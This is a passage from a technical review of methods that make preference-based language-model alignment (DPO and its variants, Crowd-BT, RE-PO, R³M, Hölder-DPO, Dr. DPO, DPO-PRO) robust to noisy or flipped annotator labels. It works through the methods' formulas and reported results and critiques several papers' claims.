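Comparisons have a structure that separate medical questions lack. If A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C, so a label on one pair helps to check labels on others. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this into Crowd-BT, which gives every item a Bradley-Terry score and every annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$. The probability of a recorded label is

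$$\eta_k\,p+(1-\eta_k)(1-p),$$

which is the mixture likelihood with a separate flip rate, $1-\eta_k$, for each person. If someone answers at random, $\eta_k=0.5$ and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the scores are, so that person's labels have no effect. If someone misread the instructions and almost always picks the worse item, $\eta_k$ is near 0 and each label counts as a vote for the other item. Crowd-BT maximises this likelihood directly, adjusting the scores and the reliabilities in turn, rather than using EM.

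Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who labelled 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, with ten labels per pair. They started Crowd-BT either by assuming that every annotator was perfect or by testing each one on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of all item pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Average reliability (Chen and colleagues) | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts as perfect | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
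|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When the annotators' average accuracy is 0.50, the crowd as a whole does no better than chance, but Crowd-BT still recovers most of the ranking because some annotators are more accurate than others. At 0.33, it produces an almost perfectly reversed ranking unless it starts from the known pairs. This happens because replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ and reversing every score gap leaves the probability of every label unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether most annotators are right or most are wrong, and the ranking Crowd-BT produces depends on the starting values.

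The gain was small on real data. When 624 people made 12,728 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry and 66.9% for taking a majority vote on each pair first. The annotators were already good, and Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect. Those ratings are weak evidence about any individual, since the average person gave only about 20 labels.

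Other models, described in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), represent each annotator's reliability with a rationality parameter that multiplies the score gap between two items. An annotator with a low value is unsure about close pairs but still mostly right about obvious ones, whereas one with a low $\eta_k$ makes mistakes even on the most obvious pairs. A related model, which can't represent an annotator who reliably picks the wrong item, ranked 68.6% of the document pairs correctly in Chen and colleagues' test.

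### How RE-PO weighs each label

Crowd-BT learns a score for each item in a fixed list, so it can't score new items. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* combined EM with the objects' attributes. RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, gets the preference probabilities from the language model itself.

RE-PO gives every recorded label a hidden variable $z$, which is 1 if the label matches the annotator's error-free preference and 0 if it is a flip. The expectation step calculates the probability that $z=1$ from the annotator's current reliability $\eta$ and the model's current probability $p$ for the label:

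$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}.$$

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives their label a probability of $p=0.2$, the probability of seeing that label because it is correct is $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. The probability of seeing it because the annotator flipped the opposite preference is $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. The posterior probability $w$ that the label is correct is therefore $0.18/0.26\approx0.69$, so the label is still more likely right than wrong. At $p=0.05$, the two products are 0.045 and 0.095, and $w$ falls to 0.32.

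RE-PO then updates the model on both possible labels, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RE-PO}}=-\,w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p).$$

The formula looks like label smoothing, except that $w$ differs from label to label and changes as the model learns. RE-PO holds $w$ fixed during the update.

Finally, RE-PO updates the reliability of each annotator who appears in the current batch of training examples:

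$$\eta_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\eta_k+\alpha\,\bar w_k,$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average $w$ of that annotator's labels in the batch. Full EM would average over all the labels each time, which is slow for a large model. With $\alpha=0.1$, as in the main experiments, an estimate of 0.90 and a batch average of 0.80 give a new estimate of 0.89.

At the start of DPO, $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, so $w$ equals $\eta$ and the estimate of each annotator's reliability doesn't change. RE-PO can improve that estimate only after the model has begun to distinguish between the outputs in a pair.

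### Why a doubted label never reverses its push

Cao and colleagues write that when $w$ approaches 0, the second term of the loss "flips the optimization direction" towards the true preference. The gradient shows otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{RE-PO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-w(1-p)+(1-w)p=-(w-p).$$

The net push towards the recorded label is therefore $w-p$. Substituting the formula for $w$ gives

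$$w-p=\frac{(2\eta-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}.$$

Every factor except $2\eta-1$ is positive when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the push has the same sign as $2\eta-1$. If the annotator is right more than half the time, even a label that is probably wrong pushes the model towards the recorded winner.

| Probability $p$ of the recorded label | Posterior $w$ at $\eta=0.9$ | Net push $w-p$ | DPO weight $1-p$ |
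|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

In the fourth row, the loss would be lowest at $p=0.32$. The model is at 0.05, so training raises $p$, but less than a third as strongly as DPO would. This makes sense because a vote for A from someone who is usually right makes A at least slightly more plausible. The model may still move towards the true preference, but only through training on other pairs. A label pushes $p$ in the opposite direction only if the annotator's estimated reliability drops below one half.

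The expression for $w-p$ is also the gradient weight of the mixture likelihood with $\varepsilon=1-\eta$. With the reliability $\eta$ fixed, RE-PO with DPO's probabilities therefore trains a model the same way as the loss Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. RE-PO's contribution is to learn $\eta$ during training and let it differ between annotators.

### Extending the method to other losses

Losses such as IPO don't supply a probability $p$. Cao and colleagues construct one by comparing the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed label:

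$$p=\sigma\big(\mathcal L_{\text{reversed}}-\mathcal L_{\text{recorded}}\big).$$

For DPO this returns the Bradley-Terry probability. For other losses it can change the objective, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and for IPO the change is large. IPO's two losses are $(h-\tfrac1{2\tau})^2$ and $(h+\tfrac1{2\tau})^2$, where $h$ is the difference between the two log-probability ratios. These losses differ by $2h/\tau$, which gives DPO's formula with $\beta=2/\tau$. With a reliability of 1, the "robust" version of IPO is therefore DPO with this $\beta$. IPO's finite target, the reason for using a squared loss, disappears.

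Something similar happens to CPO, a loss that drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred output. In RE-PO's version, that term only makes the model's probability respond more steeply to the gap between the two outputs. Improvements over standard IPO or CPO may therefore come partly from the changed loss, so DPO gives the clearest test of the reliability estimates.

### When the labels can reveal reliability

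Cao and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, repeated updates bring $\eta_k$ to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. They assume that the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning $p$ equals the true preference probability before any flips, and that not all preferences are even splits. Under those assumptions, the likelihood as a function of $\eta_k$ has a single peak, at the true value.

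The calibration assumption carries most of the weight. Take again the case in which 90% of people prefer A, 20% of labels are flips and A therefore receives 74% of the labels. Four models of the situation fit that share perfectly:

| Model's preference for A | Estimated reliability | Predicted share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 74% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 82% | 87.5% | 74% |
| 74% | 100% | 74% |

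The calibrated model in the second row gives the correct reliability, while the model in the last row, which has learned the raw labels, implies that nobody makes mistakes. The labels determine only the product $(2\eta-1)(p-\tfrac12)$, so a weak preference recorded accurately looks the same as a strong preference recorded carelessly. More data of the same kind won't solve this identifiability problem if the model is flexible enough to fit any probability on any pair.

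Comparing annotators can show which one is more reliable, but not how reliable each one is. If one person chooses A on 74% of such pairs and another on 62%, the first is more reliable, but their reliabilities could be 80% and 65%, or 100% and 75%.

Memorisation makes the problem worse. With one label per pair, the mixture loss reaches zero if the model gives every recorded label a probability of 1 and the reliability $\eta$ is also 1. Fixing $\eta$ at 0.9 keeps the loss from falling below $-\log0.9\approx0.11$ and stops overfitting from raising the reliability. Learning $\eta$ removes this protection. In RE-PO, each memorised label raises the average $w$, which raises the estimated reliability.

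A less flexible model can avoid the ambiguity. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues used one label on each of 4,000 pairs, and Crowd-BT's estimates of annotator reliability correlated at about 0.95 with the true values. It also ranked the items better than when the 4,000 labels were divided among 400 pairs, ten to a pair (about 95% against 89%). Each of the 100 items appeared in about 80 comparisons, and the model had to fit all of them using a single score for that item. Language-model data sets often contain each reply only once, so the only comparable constraint is the network's tendency to treat similar replies alike.

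### What repeated labels add

When several people label the same pair, their agreement gives information about reliability that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose that each pair has one right answer and that annotators err independently. If $A_{12}$ is the rate at which annotators 1 and 2 agree, then

$$2A_{12}-1=(2\eta_1-1)(2\eta_2-1).$$

An agreement rate of 74% fits reliabilities of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%, since one equation can't determine two unknowns. A third annotator adds one unknown and two equations. If the third agrees with the first on 66% of pairs and with the second on 62%, then

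$$(2\eta_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,$$

so $\eta_1=0.9$, and the other two reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. This assumes that the annotators do better than chance, because the mirror-image solution fits equally well.

More generally, too, two noisy labels per item don't determine the error rates, but three do. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on classification with few labels, reproduces a proof of this. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the same theorem to three noisy labels whose errors are independent. Labels that share a bias don't meet this condition.

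The formula also assumes that each pair has one right answer, so it can mistake disagreement for error. If every pair splits opinion 60 to 40 and nobody makes a mistake, annotators agree 52% of the time, and the formula rates each of them as 60% reliable. Asking the same person again avoids this problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes scoring each annotator by how consistently they answer over time, across different wordings, and when the two outputs swap places, then multiplying the loss on their labels by that score. Someone with an unusual but stable opinion would keep full weight, but so would someone with a stable bias, such as a taste for long answers.

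*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to data sets with several labels per pair. The true answer can be A, B or a tie, and each annotator has a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of true answer and recorded label. EM estimates the tables. The method, called RGPO, then drops the inferred ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

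A reliability score is meaningful only within the model that produced it. Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.646 on MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. Cao and colleagues fitted RE-PO to the same number of MultiPref annotators and found that most had reliabilities near 1. Huang and colleagues average a person's accuracy over three possible answers, one of which is a tie, so guessing scores about 0.33. RE-PO has only two answers, and it can account for a disagreement on a close pair by moving $p$ towards one half instead of lowering the annotator's estimated reliability.

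Huang and colleagues also found that most annotators with scores below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The model accounts for difficulty only by allowing ties, so someone who happened to receive hard pairs would probably look less reliable, although they say the scores allow for how hard each person's pairs were.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, RGPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref from 35.6% to 38.3%, corrected for answer length. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the agreement weights, so most of the gain came from the estimation step. That step also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% of the data. RGPO discards ties, so this result doesn't show that reliability estimates work best when every pair is kept.

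### RE-PO's results on language models

Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on replies to prompts from UltraFeedback, without adding any label flips. They also tested SimPO, which replaces the reference model with the average log-probability per token. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss (Cao and colleagues) | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: standard | Llama: smoothing | Llama: RE-PO |
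|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat smoothing in six. Robust DPO's unbiased loss scored 28.1% with Mistral and 37.3% with Llama, both below plain DPO, although it had beaten plain DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' own dialogue tests. RE-PO added about 11% to training time on average.

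These runs don't test whether it helps to tell annotators apart. The data set doesn't record who or what gave each label, so Cao and colleagues assumed a single annotator. They justify this by noting that a mixed group has an average reliability, which is true, but using the average loses information about each label. If half the labels come from someone with a reliability of 0.95 and half from someone with 0.65, then for a label at $p=0.2$ the posterior $w$ should be 0.83 if the first person gave it and 0.32 if the second did. With the pooled reliability of 0.8, it is 0.50 either way. The main results are evidence for the mixture loss with a flip rate learned during training.

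On MultiPref, RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. It raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. The gains were similar with a second AI judge. Cao and colleagues don't report a run on this data with a single reliability shared by all annotators, so it's unclear how much the individual estimates contributed.

Results also depended on the settings. With Mistral and DPO, a starting reliability of 0.9 gave the 35.5% in the table, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave 30.9%, 31.1% and 31.4%. In theory the starting value shouldn't matter, so the conditions of the theorem evidently didn't hold in training. Changing $\alpha$ gave scores between 30.1% and 33.4%. Every setting beat DPO's 28.5%, although without the length correction the two smallest values of $\alpha$ did slightly worse than DPO. The main experiments used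 the setting that scored highest on this benchmark, so a developer who can't tune as carefully would probably gain two to five points rather than seven.

RE-PO's posteriors for individual labels can be sensible. One UltraFeedback prompt asks the model to identify a text's topic by replying with only a number from 1 to 14. Both responses give the right number, but the recorded winner continues with a long series of invented problems, while the loser adds a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. If the reliability was about 0.9, the label's gradient weight was about 0.03, compared with more than 0.99 in DPO.

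Cao and colleagues tested whether RE-PO could recover known error rates by training a model with half a billion parameters on copies of UltraFeedback with added random flips. They defined true reliability as agreement with GPT-4o's labels. RE-PO's estimates tracked it closely, both for one annotator and for two annotators of whom only the second had added flips. Both results are encouraging, especially the one for a single annotator, because a sufficiently flexible model could have fit the flips as weak preferences. But random flips are the kind of error that RE-PO assumes, and the two-annotator test used copies of the same data set, so each pair had two labels. Cao and colleagues also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat the wrong labels as reliable, as Crowd-BT did when most of its annotators were wrong.

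### A separate correction for each pair

If the errors are few and don't follow any person, a reliability for each annotator is of little use. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give every pair its own correction $\delta_i$, which they add to the score gap. Their method, R³M, minimises

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

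A large enough correction could explain away any label, so the penalty $\lambda$ makes corrections costly and keeps most of them at exactly zero. For a given model, the best correction has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i=\max\!\Big\{\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-\Delta_i,\;0\Big\}.$$

A pair receives a correction only when $p<1-\lambda$, and the correction raises its probability to exactly $1-\lambda$. The gradient weight is therefore

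$$\min(1-p,\ \lambda).$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a label at $p=0.05$ has a weight of 0.7 instead of DPO's 0.95, and every label with $p$ above 0.3 keeps its DPO weight. R³M's corrections therefore cap the weight, whereas RE-PO reduces the weight of a strongly contradicted label towards zero. As a result, R³M protects less against flipped labels than RE-PO does, but correct labels can do more to correct the model's errors.

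Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards can be as accurate as with clean data if the number of wrong labels is small compared with the number of possible prompt-and-output combinations. But the theorem uses such a high penalty on corrections that it doesn't cover the method in use. It sets $\lambda=1/n$ in an objective that averages the loss over $n$ pairs but not the penalty, so each unit of correction adds as much to the objective as a full unit of loss on that pair. Since a unit of correction never lowers the loss by that much, every correction is zero. The theorem therefore describes standard training, which can evidently tolerate a few errors by itself. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the error term in the bound doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

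Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M with its corrections on three simulated robot tasks. They made labels wrong by adding randomness to close comparisons, by giving more weight to the last moments of each clip, or by reversing the clearest preferences. R³M beat the standard loss in every setting but one, though the results often overlapped between runs. With moderate randomness, a four-legged robot reached 85% of the return that the true reward produces when trained with R³M and 67% with the standard loss. A one-legged robot reached 65% with R³M and 41% with the standard loss. R³M gained less when the clearest preferences were reversed. At the highest rate of these errors, the four-legged robot reached 26% with R³M and 21% with the standard loss.

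For language, Llama-2-7B was trained on human comparisons with no artificial errors added, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged its outputs against those of the fine-tuned starting model. Adding the corrections to DPO raised its win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on Reddit summaries. A filter that requires training the model twice did about as well on the summaries, at 62.6%, but worse than plain DPO on the dialogues, at 55.1%.

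R³M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude agreed with the recorded label less often on the corrected pairs than on the rest. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summary labels may be noisier. But these percentages aren't error rates, because they depend on the choice of $\lambda$ as well as on the labels. Researchers and annotators also agreed less often on the dialogue pairs than on the summary pairs, which suggests that the dialogue labels are noisier.

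## Losses and weights that limit the pull of any single label

R³M works without a flip rate or a record of who gave each label, but a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction still gets the maximum weight. Several other losses let that weight fall towards zero. They keep every pair in the data set, but pairs with almost no weight barely affect training.

### Symmetric losses

Write $\ell(\Delta)$ for the loss on a recorded label with score gap $\Delta$. The loss on the reversed label is $\ell(-\Delta)$. A loss is symmetric if the two always add up to the same constant:

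$$\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)=K.$$

If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are flips, the expected loss on a pair whose true label has gap $\Delta$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\big(K-\ell(\Delta)\big)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K.$$

With a symmetric loss, uniform flips below 50% only multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant. The same model therefore still has the lowest loss, and the developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. DPO's loss isn't symmetric, since the losses for the two labels add up to 1.39 at a gap of 0 and 3.10 at a gap of 3.

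The simplest useful example is the sigmoid loss, $1-p$, which ROPO adds to DPO's loss. The reversed label has a loss of $p$, so the two losses always sum to 1. The gradient weight is $p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when the model gives both labels equal probability ($p=0.5$). A label with $p=0.1$ has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.90 in DPO.

This protection has a price. Like the mixture loss, the sigmoid loss mutes a correct but surprising label as much as a slip.

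Symmetric losses also preserve the order of preferences but not their strength. They always give a label and its reverse the same weight, so the majority label decides each pair, and the model learns even a narrow majority as a certainty.

### SymPO and the order of outputs

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's loss with symmetric losses in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, and call the method SymPO. They prove that the trained model's outputs get more true reward on average than the reference model's if the learned reward is rank-preserving, meaning that it puts outputs in the same order as the true reward, whatever the distances between them. Training on such a reward moves probability from worse outputs to better ones.

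Their theorem shows that, with unlimited data, the common symmetric losses produce a rank-preserving reward. This assumes that for each pair, most people prefer the better output, and that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data. The theorem guarantees an improvement but does not show how large it will be.

DPO also keeps the order of a single pair under uniform flips, but its compressed gaps can reverse the order of outputs that annotators rarely compare directly. The sigmoid loss has no finite target gaps that could conflict between pairs. Widening every gap in the right order lowers the loss on all pairs, so even rare direct comparisons of two outputs would determine their order, though it remains undetermined if there are none.

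Nishimori and colleagues also allow different flip rates for the two labels. Suppose annotators favour whichever reply appears first, and reverse 40% of the judgments that should go to the second reply but none of the others. If the replies appear in random order, this is equivalent to flipping every label with 20% probability. This reasoning doesn't hold for the paper's own example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's replies over GPT-3.5's, because shuffling the positions doesn't remove that bias. If 60% of people prefer a GPT-3.5 reply and annotators reverse 40% of those judgments, GPT-4's reply gets 64% of the labels, and a symmetric loss learns the wrong order with complete confidence.

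The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit more likely to win. A small network trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes, long enough to memorise labels. The table shows how often it then picked the larger digit in new pairs.

| Loss (Nishimori and colleagues) | Symmetric? | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in DPO) | No | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
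| Unhinged, $1-\Delta$ | Yes | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | Yes | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The unhinged loss always gives every label the same weight. It is symmetric, but with 20% of labels flipped it did no better than the logistic loss. The sigmoid and ramp losses, which give less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions, did far better. With finite data, reducing the weight of those labels seems to matter more than the symmetry that the proof depends on.

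For language models, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss scored 63.3% without added flips and 60.7% with 40% of labels flipped, while DPO fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. On Anthropic's dialogues, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points without added flips and by 2.5 points with 40% flipped. ROPO's loss, without its filter or resampling, was close to the sigmoid loss throughout and trailed it by 2.3 points on UltraFeedback with 40% flipped.

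Chowdhury and colleagues' unbiased loss did no better than DPO in these runs, even when given the true flip rate. This result may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix writes the unbiased loss with the sign used for smoothing. If the code has the same error, the runs tested smoothing instead of the unbiased loss.

### Hölder-DPO and redescending influence

Robust statistics describes fading weights using the influence function, which measures how far the learned parameters move when a small share of bad data enters the training set. An objective is redescending if the influence of a bad data point falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. DPO's objective is not redescending, because the weight of a wrong label approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 0.

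Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, designed Hölder-DPO to have this property. For each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Hölder}}=-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}+\gamma\,p^{1+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly contradicted labels lose influence. Differentiating with respect to the score gap gives the gradient weight

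$$w_{\text{Hölder}}=\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2.$$

At the default $\gamma=2$, this is $6p^2(1-p)^2$, or six times the square of the sigmoid loss's weight. The losses for a label and its reverse then add up to $-1$ for every $p$, so Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss at this setting. Like SymPO, it therefore tolerates uniform flips but also turns narrow preferences into certainties.

In the mixture likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, a label's weight falls to zero as the probability the model gives that label approaches zero. This makes the method redescending, so Fujisawa and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that no earlier alignment method was.

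Their more unusual result is an estimate of the share of bad labels that needs no clean data. If wrong labels have no influence, training effectively fits the model to the correct labels alone, which make up only a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable factor $\xi$ and look for the value that fits the whole data set best, which should be close to $1-\varepsilon$. Their formula simplifies to

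$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{1+\gamma}}},$$

where a bar means the average over all recorded labels. If 80% of labels have $p=1$ and the rest have $p=0$, each average is 0.8 and the estimate is 20%, as it should be.

The estimate assumes that the right model would give every flipped label a probability near zero and every correct label a high one. Near ties break this assumption. Suppose half the pairs are obvious, with $p=1$, and the other half are true coin tosses, with $p=0.5$. Nobody has flipped a label, yet with $\gamma=2$ the formula gives

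$$1-\frac{0.75\times0.625}{0.5625}\approx17\%.$$

On film reviews, where the team knew the true flip rate, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of labels flipped, the default setting gave an estimate of 24%. About 93% of the labels it marked as wrong were flips, so it found roughly 55% of all the flips. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the labels marked as wrong were then flips. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can't tell which setting to trust.

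Detection of reversed pairs was nearly perfect on Golden HH, probably because many of the preferred answers in that data set are GPT-4 replies. A harder test used two larger models and multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. The models won 63.1% and 64.7% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO, against 58.0% and 60.2% when trained with DPO.

When no labels were deliberately flipped, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data were bad. In many of the pairs it marked, both replies gave the information that a harmful request asked for. These may be cases with no good answer rather than labeling mistakes, so the 25% isn't a measured error rate. Removing the marked pairs still improved every method tested. Plain DPO on the reduced data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data, even though Hölder-DPO was designed to keep every pair.

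### Dr. DPO: worst case or best case?

A pair's weight can also depend on the rest of the data set. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the least favourable data set within some distance of the real one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply it to DPO in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* because preferences differ between regions and groups, and change over time. The least favourable data set contains more of whatever the model gets wrong, so this training gives high-loss pairs more weight, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. That may help a neglected group, but it amplifies errors when the high losses come from flipped labels.

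Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as worst-case training against flips. Its loss over $N$ pairs is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\exp\Big(\frac{\log p_i}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]=-\beta'\log\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^{1/\beta'}\Big],$$

and the weight of pair $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1N\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta'}}\,(1-p_i).$$

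The fraction grows with $p_i$, so it gives more weight to labels that already agree with the model. The derivation selects the data set with the highest log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss. Dr. DPO is described as training on a worst case, but it actually trains on a best case, which protects it from flipped labels.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two labels whose log-probabilities are $-0.1$ and $-1.0$. At $\beta'=0.1$, their weights are about 2.0 and 0.0, so the second label has almost no effect on training. At the default, $\beta'=1$, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. True worst-case training with the same strength would swap these last two weights.

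At the default setting, the loss is $-\log$ of the average $p$, so minimizing it maximizes the average $p$. Minimizing the sigmoid loss does the same, although the two methods derive from different theories. Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO as not redescending, but the weight above falls to zero as $p$ approaches zero.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO and Dr. DPO. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the share of test pairs ranked correctly fell from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO and from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Dr. DPO's replies beat the data set's preferred ones 56.7% of the time with no added flips and 61.7% with 40% flipped, while DPO's rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Flipping labels shouldn't improve a model, so the 12.7-point lead at 40% probably overstates the benefit, and the ranking results are more consistent.

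Giving more weight to labels the model agrees with works only while most of those labels are correct. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that if a model fits an attacker's labels, the correct labels that oppose them become harder to fit. Dr. DPO would then give the attacker's labels more weight.

### DPO-PRO: doubting only the preference

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do use a true worst case, but only for the preference probability within each pair. Their method, DPO-PRO, takes the prompts and replies as given, so it can't put extra weight on unusual pairs. It needs an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer A, for example from several votes or an AI judge's confidence. It then moves $q$ against the model's current opinion:

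$$\hat q=\begin{cases}q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if the model favours A,}\\[2pt] q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if the model favours B,}\end{cases}$$

with $\hat q$ kept between 0 and 1. The number $\rho$ sets the amount of doubt.

At $\rho=0.1$, the largest value tested, if 70% of votes favour A, the model learns a preference for A of only about 55%. If 60% favour A, the target is 44% when the model's preference for A is above 50% and 76% when it is below, so the model ends up at 50%. Any other vote share between about 35% and 65% also produces a 50% preference. The sigmoid loss would turn the same 60% into 100%.

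With one label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the square root is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first, which again requires the developer to choose a number. *TPO* (2026) handles single labels by training on the worst-case loss when each label can be reversed with a limited probability. This gives the score gap a finite target, as smoothing does, but it doesn't weaken a label that the model already contradicts, because reversing that label would lower the loss.

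Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, using a reward model to supply the preference probabilities and to evaluate the results. The table gives the best result from the three DPO-PRO settings in each column.

| Win rate (Kim and colleagues) | No noise | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO | 32.6% | 27.8% | 24.1% |

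According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO did best on this measure at every noise level, but it came last at 30%. Its lead at 60% came where a method does well by learning little from the data, because the data favour the worse reply when more than half the preference is reversed.

In a second task, Llama-3-8B wrote reward functions that decide which mothers in a health programme receive phone calls. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Caution could plausibly explain DPO-PRO's lower win rate on clean data, but it doesn't explain why that rate rose by almost 29 points when labels were flipped.

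### Limits on outliers, and weights that a network learns

In statistics, winsorizing means replacing extreme values with a cut-off value instead of deleting them. *PORT* (2026) describes Winsorized DPO, or wDPO, as a method that similarly reweights whole responses to limit the influence of outlying pairs. A later version of wDPO, renamed *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the model's own score gaps to regulate training, and argues that a global correction overlooks how unreliable pairs distort each batch. WDPO, with a capital W, is a different method. It is the Wasserstein version of worst-case training from Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, and is designed for changing preferences, not flipped labels.

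All of these methods fix the shape of the weight in advance. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, let a small network learn it. They start from what ideal weights would do. If labels for A have weight $g_A$ and labels for B have weight $g_B$, and a share $\tilde q$ of labels favours A, the model learns a score gap of

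$$\log\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}+\log\frac{g_A}{g_B}.$$

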